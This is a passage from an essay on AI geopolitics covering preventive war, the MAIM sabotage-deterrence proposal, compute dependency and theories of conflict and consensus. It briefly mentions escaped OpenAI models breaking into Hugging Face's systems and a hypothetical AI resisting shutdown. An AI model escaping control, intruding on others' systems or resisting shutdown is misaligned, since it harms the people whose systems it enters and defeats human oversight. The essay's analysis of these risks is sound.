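The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that the commitment problem is the greater of the two dangers. It describes a significant risk that a state would attack a rival before the rival gained superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks). Fearon is less worried. He argues in the 2025 collection that even a very advanced AI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The attacker could not test the strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep them off computer networks. Even a state with a huge lead in AI therefore could not safely invade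 a nuclear power. Fearon expects more trouble from small groups that use AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

Nuclear weapons also give the weaker state less reason to fight. If each side lost 5 from war instead of 0.1, B could expect 4 − 5 = −1 from fighting and would do better to surrender the prize for ever. Losses on that scale make a deliberate war between the United States and China over AI unlikely, but they would not protect either country from a stronger rival's economic and political demands. A state facing such demands would look for a less destructive way than war to stop its rival from pulling ahead.

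### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, since they would be in danger whether it succeeded or its makers lost control of it. They also argue that if every state expected this, none would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers. Eric Schmidt's work for the Pentagon is described earlier in this report.

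The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with model training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position, because large AI projects depend on big, vulnerable buildings. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to agree on which projects are unacceptable, build data centres away from cities and let others inspect them.

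The proposal is an ingenious answer to the commitment problem because B can prevent its own chances from falling without relying on A to keep a promise. It also fits work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, summarised in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. They found that rivals can deter a state from investing in new weapons if everyone can see the investments before they pay off, so wars of this kind require some uncertainty about who is building what. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much rivals can see.

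Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states can monitor rivals' AI projects well enough. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Developers might also hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites. In comments under the article, defenders of the proposal replied that a project crosses a clear line when thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people. They expect this stage to last for months and to be visible from outside. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this stage from the present use of AI to assist human researchers.

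That line is clear in principle but would be hard to police. A company could keep a few dozen people in nominal charge of research that its models mostly do, and a foreign spy would have to judge how much those people contributed. Satellites can show the size of a data centre and the power it draws, but not whether the company is using its chips to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, identifies the same assumption in *Refining MAIM*, namely that states can both notice dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

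Sabotage might also fail. Developers can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could protect its machines from both hackers and missiles. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It caused no war, which favours the proposal, but Iran replaced the machines and later installed many more. Even a short delay could be valuable if a rival is months from a decisive lead, though the saboteur would have to keep attacking.

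Some defenders accept that AI projects may become harder to attack and argue that states should deliberately keep them vulnerable. A government would then have to leave its most valuable technology open to attack by China or the United States without also exposing it to criminals and terrorists, which would be a lot to ask. The companies that paid for the data centres would probably object as well.

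The most serious objection is that threats could lead to war. In nuclear deterrence, a government promises to respond to an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, in response to research that most people regard as legal and normal. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would take an enormous risk by attacking. Knowing this, American leaders might dismiss a genuine Chinese threat as a bluff and continue the research.

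Governments may also blame the wrong party. If escaped models broke into a foreign data centre, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the government there could easily mistake the intrusion for deliberate sabotage. Agreed rules and hotlines between governments would reduce this risk, but rivals who can negotiate these may also be able to agree on limits on AI itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments would run such risks because the alternative is worse. Russia, for instance, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This is convincing if leaders believe superintelligence brings domination. If they agree with Fearon that nuclear weapons would still protect them, they have much less reason to attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, points out that leaders' beliefs will matter more than who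 is right. A government could start a war to prevent an attack its rival was never capable of.

Other strategists would rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Resilience would make a rival's lead less decisive, so a state that fell behind would have less reason to fight. Resilience would not help much if a superintelligence could overcome any defence, but in that case sabotage would have to succeed every time.

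### When companies own the technology

Realists developed their theories around armies and nuclear weapons, which belong to governments. The most capable AI models belong to private companies with their own aims. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in 2023 that technology companies now hold the kind of power that only states used to have, in what they called a "technopolar" order. If they are right, a theory that treats only states as important leaves out several of the main players.

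Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect companies to cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them. Singh and Reuel also expect both cooperation and competition. Beşen reaches a similar conclusion from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which each side had something the other needed.

Waltz anticipated the objection in 1979, when multinational companies already seemed to be outgrowing states. He argued that states set the terms on which everyone else operates and can change them in a crisis. The East India Company, for example, ruled much of India with a private army larger than Britain's own, but the British government took over its territories and troops after the rebellion of 1857. AI companies have no armies, and their data centres stand on land that governments control. A realist would therefore expect governments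 to increase their control over these companies as AI becomes more important to military power, and would see the companies' present freedom as a sign that governments do not yet feel seriously threatened.

This answer is convincing about who would win an open confrontation, but a government may never want one. Britain let the East India Company govern in India for about a century before taking over, and the company's interests shaped British policy throughout. Developers can likewise influence what their government regards as a threat, for instance by warning that China is about to overtake America.

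Powell showed how such divisions inside a country can cause a war that makes no sense for the country as a whole. If victory would help the ruling faction keep power, its leaders may prefer a larger share of what is left after a war to a smaller share of what peace would bring. The same reasoning could apply to an AI race, since a company may profit from a race that leaves both countries less safe. Realists who treat each state as a single player would attribute the race to anarchy even if the companies had done most to start it.

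The realist answer also works better for some states than for others. The United States and China can give orders to leading developers because those developers operate on their soil, but most governments have no leading developers to command. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission that warned in 2024 of "a one-way dependence on other countries", and France is richer and has more AI researchers than nearly all the states in the same position.

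## Rich countries and dependent ones

Realists can say little about countries without a leading AI developer except that they are weak. Dependency theorists try to explain how countries end up in that position and why so few escape it. They argue that poor countries are poor largely because of the terms of their dealings with rich ones, so more trade on the same terms will not help them catch up. For AI, this implies that a few countries will own the best models and chips, while the rest supply cheap labor and data and pay for access to the resulting systems.

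### How trade could keep a country poor

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch calculated in 1949 that by the 1930s, a given quantity of raw materials bought less than two-thirds of the manufactured goods it had bought in the 1870s. He thought that Latin America's terms of trade, the ratio of its export prices to its import prices, had worsened because rich countries kept the gains from their better technology while poor countries passed theirs on to rich ones.

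Suppose a country sells 100 tonnes of coffee at $1,000 a tonne and spends the $100,000 on ten tractors at $10,000 each. Its farmers learn to grow twice as much, but competition among them halves the price to $500, so 200 tonnes still earn $100,000. The foreign tractor makers also double their output per worker, but they have few competitors and strong unions, so the gain goes into profits and wages, and a tractor still costs $10,000. The country's terms of trade have halved, and it now gives twice as much coffee for the same ten tractors. If the price of tractors had halved too, it would have got 20.

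Arghiri Emmanuel, a Greek economist working in Paris, argued in *Unequal Exchange* (1969) that any product can have this effect if wages differ enough. If equally productive workers earn $2 an hour in one country and $20 in another, and employers in both add a 25 per cent markup, an hour's output sells for $2.50 in the first and $25 in the second. The poorer country then trades ten hours of its work for one hour of the richer country's. Most economists reply that wages differ mainly because productivity does, which would make the exchange far less unequal. Prebisch's trend also has exceptions. The prices of many raw materials rose steeply in the 2000s because of demand from Chinese factories.

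Prebisch wanted Latin American governments to build up their own industries behind tariffs. The German-American economist Andre Gunder Frank thought this too timid. He argued in 1966 that contact with rich countries had made Latin America poor, and that its industries had grown fastest when the world wars and the Depression cut it off from them. He wanted the region to break with the capitalist world altogether.

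The American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein, in *The Modern World-System* (1974), treated the world economy as one system with three zones. Core countries make things that few others can make, and their strong governments protect the resulting profits. Peripheral countries sell things that many others can make, so competition keeps their prices low. Semi-peripheral countries do some of each. Wallerstein thought they stabilise the system, because they also profit from the periphery and so have little reason to side with the periphery against the core. Production of a good can move between zones. Cotton cloth made England rich around 1800, but once many countries could make it, the profits shrank and the mills moved to poorer places.

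### Where the compute is

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three senses in which a country can have compute: the data centres are on its territory, its companies own them, or its companies supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. Only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres, and more than 150 had virtually no access to the compute needed for training, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) reports that American and Chinese companies own over 90 per cent of these data centres. Most of them use chips from Nvidia, an American company. A data centre in France may therefore have both a foreign owner and a foreign chip supplier.

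*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, groups countries by what their compute is good for. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running them, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud compute for AI. The United States has by far the most capacity. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, puts its share of the world's advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* puts China's share at 15 per cent. The World Bank estimates that the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries.

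These figures show inequality but not exploitation. A Nigerian accountant can use a model that runs in Virginia, just as airlines in most countries fly aircraft built in Seattle or Toulouse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that for governments far from the frontier of AI, adopting foreign systems quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Dependency theorists need to show that a country like Nigeria gets a bad price for what it sells, or that somebody can use its dependence against it.

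### Data labour and the charge of colonialism

Poor countries sell data labelling, among other things, to the AI industry. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Kenyans through a contractor, Sama, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that a filter could learn to recognise them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered other costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74. Someone who earns $2 an hour must work ten hours to pay for a $20 monthly subscription to an AI model, while an American who earns $40 an hour must work 30 minutes.

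Labellers have little leverage because their employers can easily move the work. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, closed to workers in Kenya. Developers now also need more specialised data, and they pay doctors, lawyers and programmers, many of them in rich countries, to produce it. Mercor, an American firm that recruits such experts, reported average pay of around $85 an hour in 2025. The gap between their pay and the labellers' resembles Emmanuel's unequal exchange but doesn't demonstrate it, because a doctor's diagnosis and a tag on a photograph are different products. A fair test would compare the pay of people in two countries who do the same labelling equally well.

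Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the industry's extraction of data a form of colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they argue that technology companies treat the records of people's lives as free for the taking, as colonisers treated land. Alalykin-Izvekov, in *Digital Antagonisms*, quotes their claim that "human life is quite literally being annexed to capital". They compare the two periods because colonialism supplied the resources for a new kind of capitalism to grow, but they don't equate the violence. They also think data colonialism has centres in both the United States and China and takes data from people everywhere, including Americans. It therefore fits poorly with Wallerstein's zones, since people in rich countries are as much a source of data as people in poor ones.

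The journalist Karen Hao makes an argument closer to dependency theory in *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to empires because they claim resources that are not theirs, such as artists' work, exploit labour, and control the production of knowledge by employing so many of the researchers. She says they also justify this with a civilising mission, in which a good empire must win before an evil one does. Her reporting from Kenya and from Venezuela, where economic collapse drove educated people into data labelling, supports the point about labour well. Her evidence on natural resources was weaker. The book mixed up units and overstated the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile, relative to that of local residents, by a factor of about a thousand. Hao later corrected the figure.

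The word "colonialism" also obscures two important differences. Unlike a colony whose silver was taken, people whose writing trained a model still have their writing, so their main loss would come later, if they lose customers to the model. Colonial governments also needed the colony's labour for as long as they stayed, whereas developers may need Kenyan labellers for only a few years, which would leave Kenya with even less bargaining power.

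### What sovereign AI programmes buy

Many governments have responded with programmes for "sovereign AI". *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines this as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough control over data, compute, models and safety. But much of the money goes to American companies. Nvidia expected sovereign AI projects to bring it $20 billion in one fiscal year, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), and Amazon planned to spend €7.8 billion on a "European Sovereign Cloud". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as among the main promoters and beneficiaries of the term "AI sovereignty".

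*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares these efforts to the fight for sovereign oil. That history is discouraging for a country acting alone. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951 but could sell very little, because foreign companies controlled the tankers and the markets. Two years later, a coup backed by Britain and the United States ended the attempt. Oil producers prevailed only in the 1970s, when many of them acted together. A buyer of AI chips is in a worse position than Iran was, because Iran's oil stayed in the ground, while chips become outdated within a few years and must be replaced by the same supplier.

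The programmes still have some benefits. A government with its own data centre can give local researchers priority and keep hospital records in the country, and a foreign power can't easily take back the machines. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps what it depends on at each layer, from minerals to models, and finds a second supplier where it can. The advice is sensible for cloud services, which have several suppliers, but much less useful for the most advanced chips.

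### Watching and cutting off

In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a rich country can use such dependence against others. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everybody gains from connecting to the hub that others already use. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect. The United States used the panopticon effect when it tapped undersea cables and the chokepoint effect when it had Iran cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

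Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML are hubs of this kind in the chip supply chain. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. TSMC is in Taiwan, but it could not run its factories without American equipment, so it gave up Huawei, one of its largest customers. Washington's later limits on AI chips for China also rely on foreign chipmakers' dependence on American technology.

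Governments can treat access to models in the same way. In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not comply without cutting off every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that the government later eased the limits on Fable but kept Mythos for selected American organisations. A foreign hospital or bank that relied on either model lost it overnight.

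Surveillance is harder to observe, but the legal power for it exists. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. *Sovereign Compute*, by ciphertalk, recounts how Microsoft's French subsidiary admitted under oath to the French Senate in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to withhold data stored in France from those authorities.

Farrell and Newman had in mind a world with one main set of hubs. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) argue in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* that when there are two, smaller countries can choose between them. They base this on a count of cloud data centres in October 2023. Outside the United States and mainland China, they found 316 clusters in 37 countries and territories, 219 of them American-owned and 97 Chinese-owned. Countries that imported more from one power tended to host more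 of its clusters. Those with a history of military disputes with a power hosted fewer, even after allowing for trade. Taiwan, for instance, imports much more from China than from the United States but has only American clusters.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues infer that governments deliberately avoid the hubs of states they fear. This is plausible for Taiwan, but elsewhere cloud companies may have chosen to stay out of hostile countries. The pattern also loses statistical significance when the researchers control for other differences between countries. A choice of two suppliers helps a country only if both sell what it needs. In 2023 that was true of ordinary cloud storage but not yet of advanced AI.

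### China's rise and the spread of its models

China is the best evidence against Frank. It was among the poorest countries in the world in 1980, and it grew by trading with rich countries, not by breaking with them. But it largely set its own terms, pressing foreign manufacturers to share technology with local partners and blocking Google and Facebook, which left room for Chinese rivals. This is close to what Prebisch recommended. Wallerstein's theory is easier to reconcile with China's rise, because it allows individual countries to move up as long as the zones remain, and because few countries could repeat what China did. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute the success of China's cloud companies to its enormous home market, and note that Europe's cloud companies remained too small to compete.

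By 2026 American companies were themselves using Chinese technology. Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that determine a model's behaviour and run it on their own machines. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found such models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word). It also cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that 60 per cent of its American traffic in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around more than most, so the share for the whole economy may be lower, but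 the data also exclude people who run downloaded models privately.

Dependency theorists of the 1960s would not have expected the richest country to import advanced technology from China because it was cheaper. Prebisch's coffee example fits surprisingly well, since Chinese engineers, like the coffee farmers, compete fiercely, prices fall, and foreign customers get most of the benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House's China committee, says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and survive on state support. It believes that Beijing accepts these losses to make other countries dependent, and that prices will rise later. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

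The committee also argues that Chinese developers made much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models. If so, they are still followers to some extent, and would fall further behind if American companies could stop this training. The Chinese government, however, now acts as if China has technology worth protecting. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls could cover the weights of models that have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten best, if the developer trained them on data that China considers important. Foreigners could still use such models online. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the government promised quick licences for open-source exports. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese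 AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without its weights.

When people use a model through a website, a government can use the website as a chokepoint by closing it. No government can recall weights that someone has already downloaded, and the developer doesn't see what users type into a model on their own servers. The June order against Anthropic would not have disrupted the service of a company in Nairobi that had built it on a downloaded Chinese model. Open models therefore reduce dependence for as long as the downloaded version is good enough.

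How long an open model stays useful without updates depends on the task. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters could keep the same one for years. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its software needs one about as good as its attackers have, so it would be at risk within months of losing access to new releases. Both also need chips to run the model, and most countries still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for those. Open models thus shift much of the dependence from the company that runs a model to the companies that make the chips, and to whoever decides whether to publish the next version. In Wallerstein's terms, models may be changing from a core product to a peripheral one, as cotton cloth did, while chips remain a core product.

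Kenya or Chile can still gain from this shift, because a country that can download one model and rent another can bargain better than one with a single supplier. Dependency theory would be weakened if companies in such countries used cheap models to build profitable businesses and kept most of the profits at home, and strengthened if the savings went into higher payments for foreign chips and cloud services, just as the gains from the coffee farmers' larger harvest went to coffee drinkers.

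## The case against reading AI politics as conflict

Critics of conflict theory think that much of AI politics involves people gaining without defeating anyone, as a company in Nairobi does when it builds a service on a free Chinese model. Some argue that people agree on most of what matters, or that no group wins often enough to count as a ruler. Others think that political opponents mostly disagree about what would work. Critics can also point out that an AI nobody could control would harm its owners along with everyone else.

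### Shared values and scattered power

ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and Nvidia's designs are of little use without one another, so each company has a strong reason to keep the others in business. Durkheim expected this kind of dependence to create obligations as well as trade. Consensus theorists can also point to rules that hardly anyone opposed. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Only two members of the House of Representatives voted against the bill, and Meta supported it even though it would have to remove such images. A conflict theorist will answer, correctly, that the law placed little burden on the platforms, but people live under many rules of this kind without any struggle.

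Pluralists assume less agreement and hold that power is spread among many groups, none of which wins on every issue. The American political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known case for this in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl traced who had initiated, changed or blocked particular decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations, rather than asking residents who had influence. In Domhoff's summary of the findings, business leaders could often block proposals that would cost them money but seldom made their own, and Yale University played little part in city politics. The mayor and his aides devised new programmes and then persuaded everyone else to support them.

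Dahl found plenty of inequality in New Haven, but he thought it was dispersed, so that people who lacked money might have votes or official positions instead. *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), which criticises the theory, uses the word "noncumulative" for his claim that no single asset gives its owners excessive power. Stone (2009), in *Through A Glass Darkly*, explains why Dahl expected inequality to be dispersed in modern cities. New Haven's patrician families once had both high social standing and political office. As elections became more democratic, and politics and business became separate careers, no one group could hold every advantage.

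American AI politics offers pluralists some good examples. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Developers won when President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety. Elon Musk is a harder case, because he owned both an AI developer and a social network, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then got a job in the government. But within months he had fallen out with Trump, and he could not stop a budget bill he had denounced. His money evidently bought him access but not control, though few people ever get that much access.

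Dahl studied only issues that somebody brought to a decision, so his method would have missed US Steel's influence in Gary. Domhoff later re-examined the New Haven evidence and argued that business leaders and Yale had done much more to bring about the redevelopment than Dahl thought. By the late 1970s, Dahl and his sometime co-author Charles Lindblom had accepted that business has a privileged position because governments depend on its investment. The pluralist claim will fail for AI if owning the best models starts to bring expertise, publicity and political office as well as money.

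### Politics as a search for the right answer

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander named another rival to conflict theory, mistake theory, in Slate Star Codex's *Conflict Vs. Mistake* in January 2018. Mistake theorists think of the state as a patient and of political opponents as doctors who disagree about the diagnosis. They want evidence and open debate, and they distrust passion because a crowd shouting outside the hospital doesn't improve the diagnosis. For conflict theorists, politics is more like asking the boss for a raise. Employees can argue their case, but the result depends mostly on how much power each side has. EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* relates the contrast to an older dispute in sociology between conflict theorists and Parsons's school.

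Alexander distinguished people who blame our problems on stupid errors from people who think the questions are really hard. The second attitude suits AI much better, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than people will do what people want. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton thinks AI may threaten human survival, and LeCun has ridiculed the idea. Class and status can't easily explain this disagreement, because the two men share them. Their employers don't explain much either, since both men worked for large technology companies, LeCun for years at Meta and Hinton for ten years at Google.

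Alexander leaned towards mistake theory but thought each theory was partly true. To show why mistake theorists value free speech, he gave the example of a hospital that is owned by a drug company and fires doctors who prescribe rivals' medicines. Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018) includes a good objection from a reader, who replied that the patient in this hospital has an opponent and that better arguments will not help. A developer that tests its own models and decides what outsiders may see is in much the same position as the drug company.

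Another reader, John Schilling, proposed a version of mistake theory that allows for selfishness. He argued that in almost every real conflict, some negotiated deal would leave everyone better off than fighting, so failing to reach one is usually a mistake. Fearon starts from a similar point about war, but a commitment problem can prevent such a deal even when neither side makes a mistake.

In another comment in the same collection, a reader argued that people who believe their opponents are power-hungry and will never compromise stop compromising too, which makes the belief come true. American and Chinese officials who each assume that the other side wants to dominate the world through AI will take precautions that look like proof of the same ambition. So conflict theory could do harm even where it is accurate. The reader conceded, however, that people who treat politics as a joint search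 for answers tend to lose to a strong faction that treats it as a war.

The two theories can be tested against each other when new evidence arrives. A mistake theorist would say that Amodei and Altman called for slower progress because they learned something from the break-in at Hugging Face. A conflict theorist would say that their staff pressured them, or that a slowdown benefits companies already ahead. If Amodei and Altman kept supporting a slowdown that let their rivals catch up, the mistake theorist would have the better explanation.

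### A danger that everyone shares

Shared danger gives even enemies a reason to cooperate, although each may still be tempted to let the others make the sacrifices. If a developer lost control of an AI that could resist being shut down, the developer's shareholders would be no safer than its critics. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Academics who wanted to regulate their companies signed it too, as did several Chinese scientists. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

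The psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied whether a common need can make hostile groups friendlier. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 eleven-year-old boys from Oklahoma City to a camp in Oklahoma's Robbers Cave State Park. They picked boys who were strangers to each other and came from similar families, so that old grudges or social differences could not account for any hostility (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, 1961). The boys formed two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, which lived apart at first and then met in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups soon traded insults, raided each other's cabins and burned flags.

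The staff then brought the groups together seven times for activities such as meals, films and firecrackers, without giving them a joint task. At one lunch, the boys threw mashed potatoes at each other. The staff next set tasks that neither group could manage alone. They secretly cut off the camp's water and blocked a tap on the tank, and boys from both groups took turns trying to clear it. The boys threw food again that evening. Over the next few days, they pooled money to hire a film and pulled a stalled truck with the rope from their tug-of-war. Sherif and colleagues concluded that only a series of such tasks had reduced the hostility.

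| Measure | After the tournament | After the shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' choices of friends that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| Eagles' choices of friends that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% |
| Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable | 76.9% | 22.6% |

These are large changes, but the adults had done much to produce the hostility. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports from interviews and records that the staff inflated scores to increase the rivalry and supplied the matches for flag burning. They had chosen athletic boys, whom they expected to be more competitive, and they let the Eagles win for fear that the losers would go home. Sherif had run a similar camp in 1953, where the boys refused to become enemies. Some of the staff pulled down a tent there, hoping one group would blame the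 other. Sherif later dismissed the study as a failure.

Perry thinks that Sherif was trying to confirm his theory rather than test it. In *Nick Haslam reviews 'The Lost Boys'*, a review of her later book on the experiment, Haslam finds her a little ungenerous and defends studying hostility on a small scale. Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, give more weight to the failed 1953 camp, where the boys had all spent time together and made friends before the staff divided them. In a separate replication, published in 1983, competition also stayed friendly among boys who already had such ties. This counts against a simple conflict theory, since competing for scarce prizes was not enough to make the boys hostile. Earlier ties may also help explain why researchers at rival AI developers, many of whom had studied or worked together, organised jointly in 2026.

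The boys' shared tasks are a poor guide to the danger from AI. Every boy could feel that he was thirsty, whereas scientists still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Everyone could also see who was pulling on the rope, but a company can secretly continue research it has promised to stop, and may win its rivals' customers by doing so. The psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the adults were a third group at the camp. They could cut off the water until the boys cooperated, but nobody can force the United States and China to cooperate in this way. The experiment suggests only that enemies can become friendlier when each plainly needs the other's help, though many people have concluded more from it.

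The experiment does offer a warning against uniting people through a common enemy. In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif recalls that a common enemy had united the groups in his first camp, in 1949. He did not use one again, because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts. American politicians who want developers and their critics to unite against China are proposing what Sherif rejected. Fear of an AI that nobody controls does not set one group of people against another.

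### Conflict that people can use

Sherif wanted to get rid of hostility, but Niccolò Machiavelli thought that some of it had kept Rome free. In his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517, he argued that in every city the nobles want to command and the people want not to be commanded. He credited Rome's best laws to the quarrels between the two, which other writers deplored. When the common people refused to enlist or marched out of the city, the nobles had to make concessions, including the tribunes, officials who could block measures that harmed the people. He was critical of the quarrels in Florence, where he wrote that the winners exiled the losers and made laws for themselves alone. Rome's quarrels did some good because each side would settle for a law and because the nobles needed soldiers.

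James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, also took conflict to be permanent. In the tenth of the *Federalist* papers (1787), he traced factions to human nature and above all to unequal property. He argued that governments could only control the effects of faction, because removing its causes would destroy liberty. His answer in the fifty-first paper was that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and its members should have personal reasons to use them. For example, a senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers becomes less important himself.

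Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to extend checks and balances to AI. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, on the grounds that these systems already make important decisions with little human involvement. They do not claim that AI is conscious or a person. But Madison's version of checks and balances depends on rivals with their own interests to defend, and a company can retrain its model whenever it likes. Counting the model as a separate actor could therefore represent the company twice. Independent courts, and auditors whom developers cannot dismiss, fit Madison's design better.

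The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, doubted that institutions could tame conflict in this way. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, where an enemy is a group that one's own group may have to fight and kill. He was especially suspicious of people who claim to act for humanity, since this casts their opponents as enemies of humanity. He would have had the same suspicion of AI developers who say they work for the benefit of all.

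The Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe accepts Schmitt's view that conflict will never end and that people cannot form a "we" without a "they", but she denies that "they" must be enemies. In a working democracy, opponents are adversaries who want to defeat each other's policies but accept each other's right to fight for them. Mouffe also argues that when experts present political choices as technical ones, people who disagree have no legitimate way to say so, and some turn to leaders who reject democracy. Her argument gives mistake theorists a reason to be cautious about leaving AI policy to a panel of engineers. Her account is less helpful for relations between the United States and China, which have no shared constitution to make them adversaries rather than enemies.

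### When states and developers help each other

Singh and Reuel illustrate each of their four relationships between states and companies with a case. The Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthens its state. Government services and surveillance systems use its models, which refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, in line with Chinese rules. The American government strengthened developers in early 2025, when Trump removed safety rules and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure by 2029.

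In the remaining two cases, one side weakens the other. The European Union weakens companies through its Digital Services Act, which places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of their annual turnover. Singh and Reuel's example of a company that weakens states is Meta. Russians used Facebook to interfere in the American election of 2016, and the company's platforms carried so much dissent in Russia that the government banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022.

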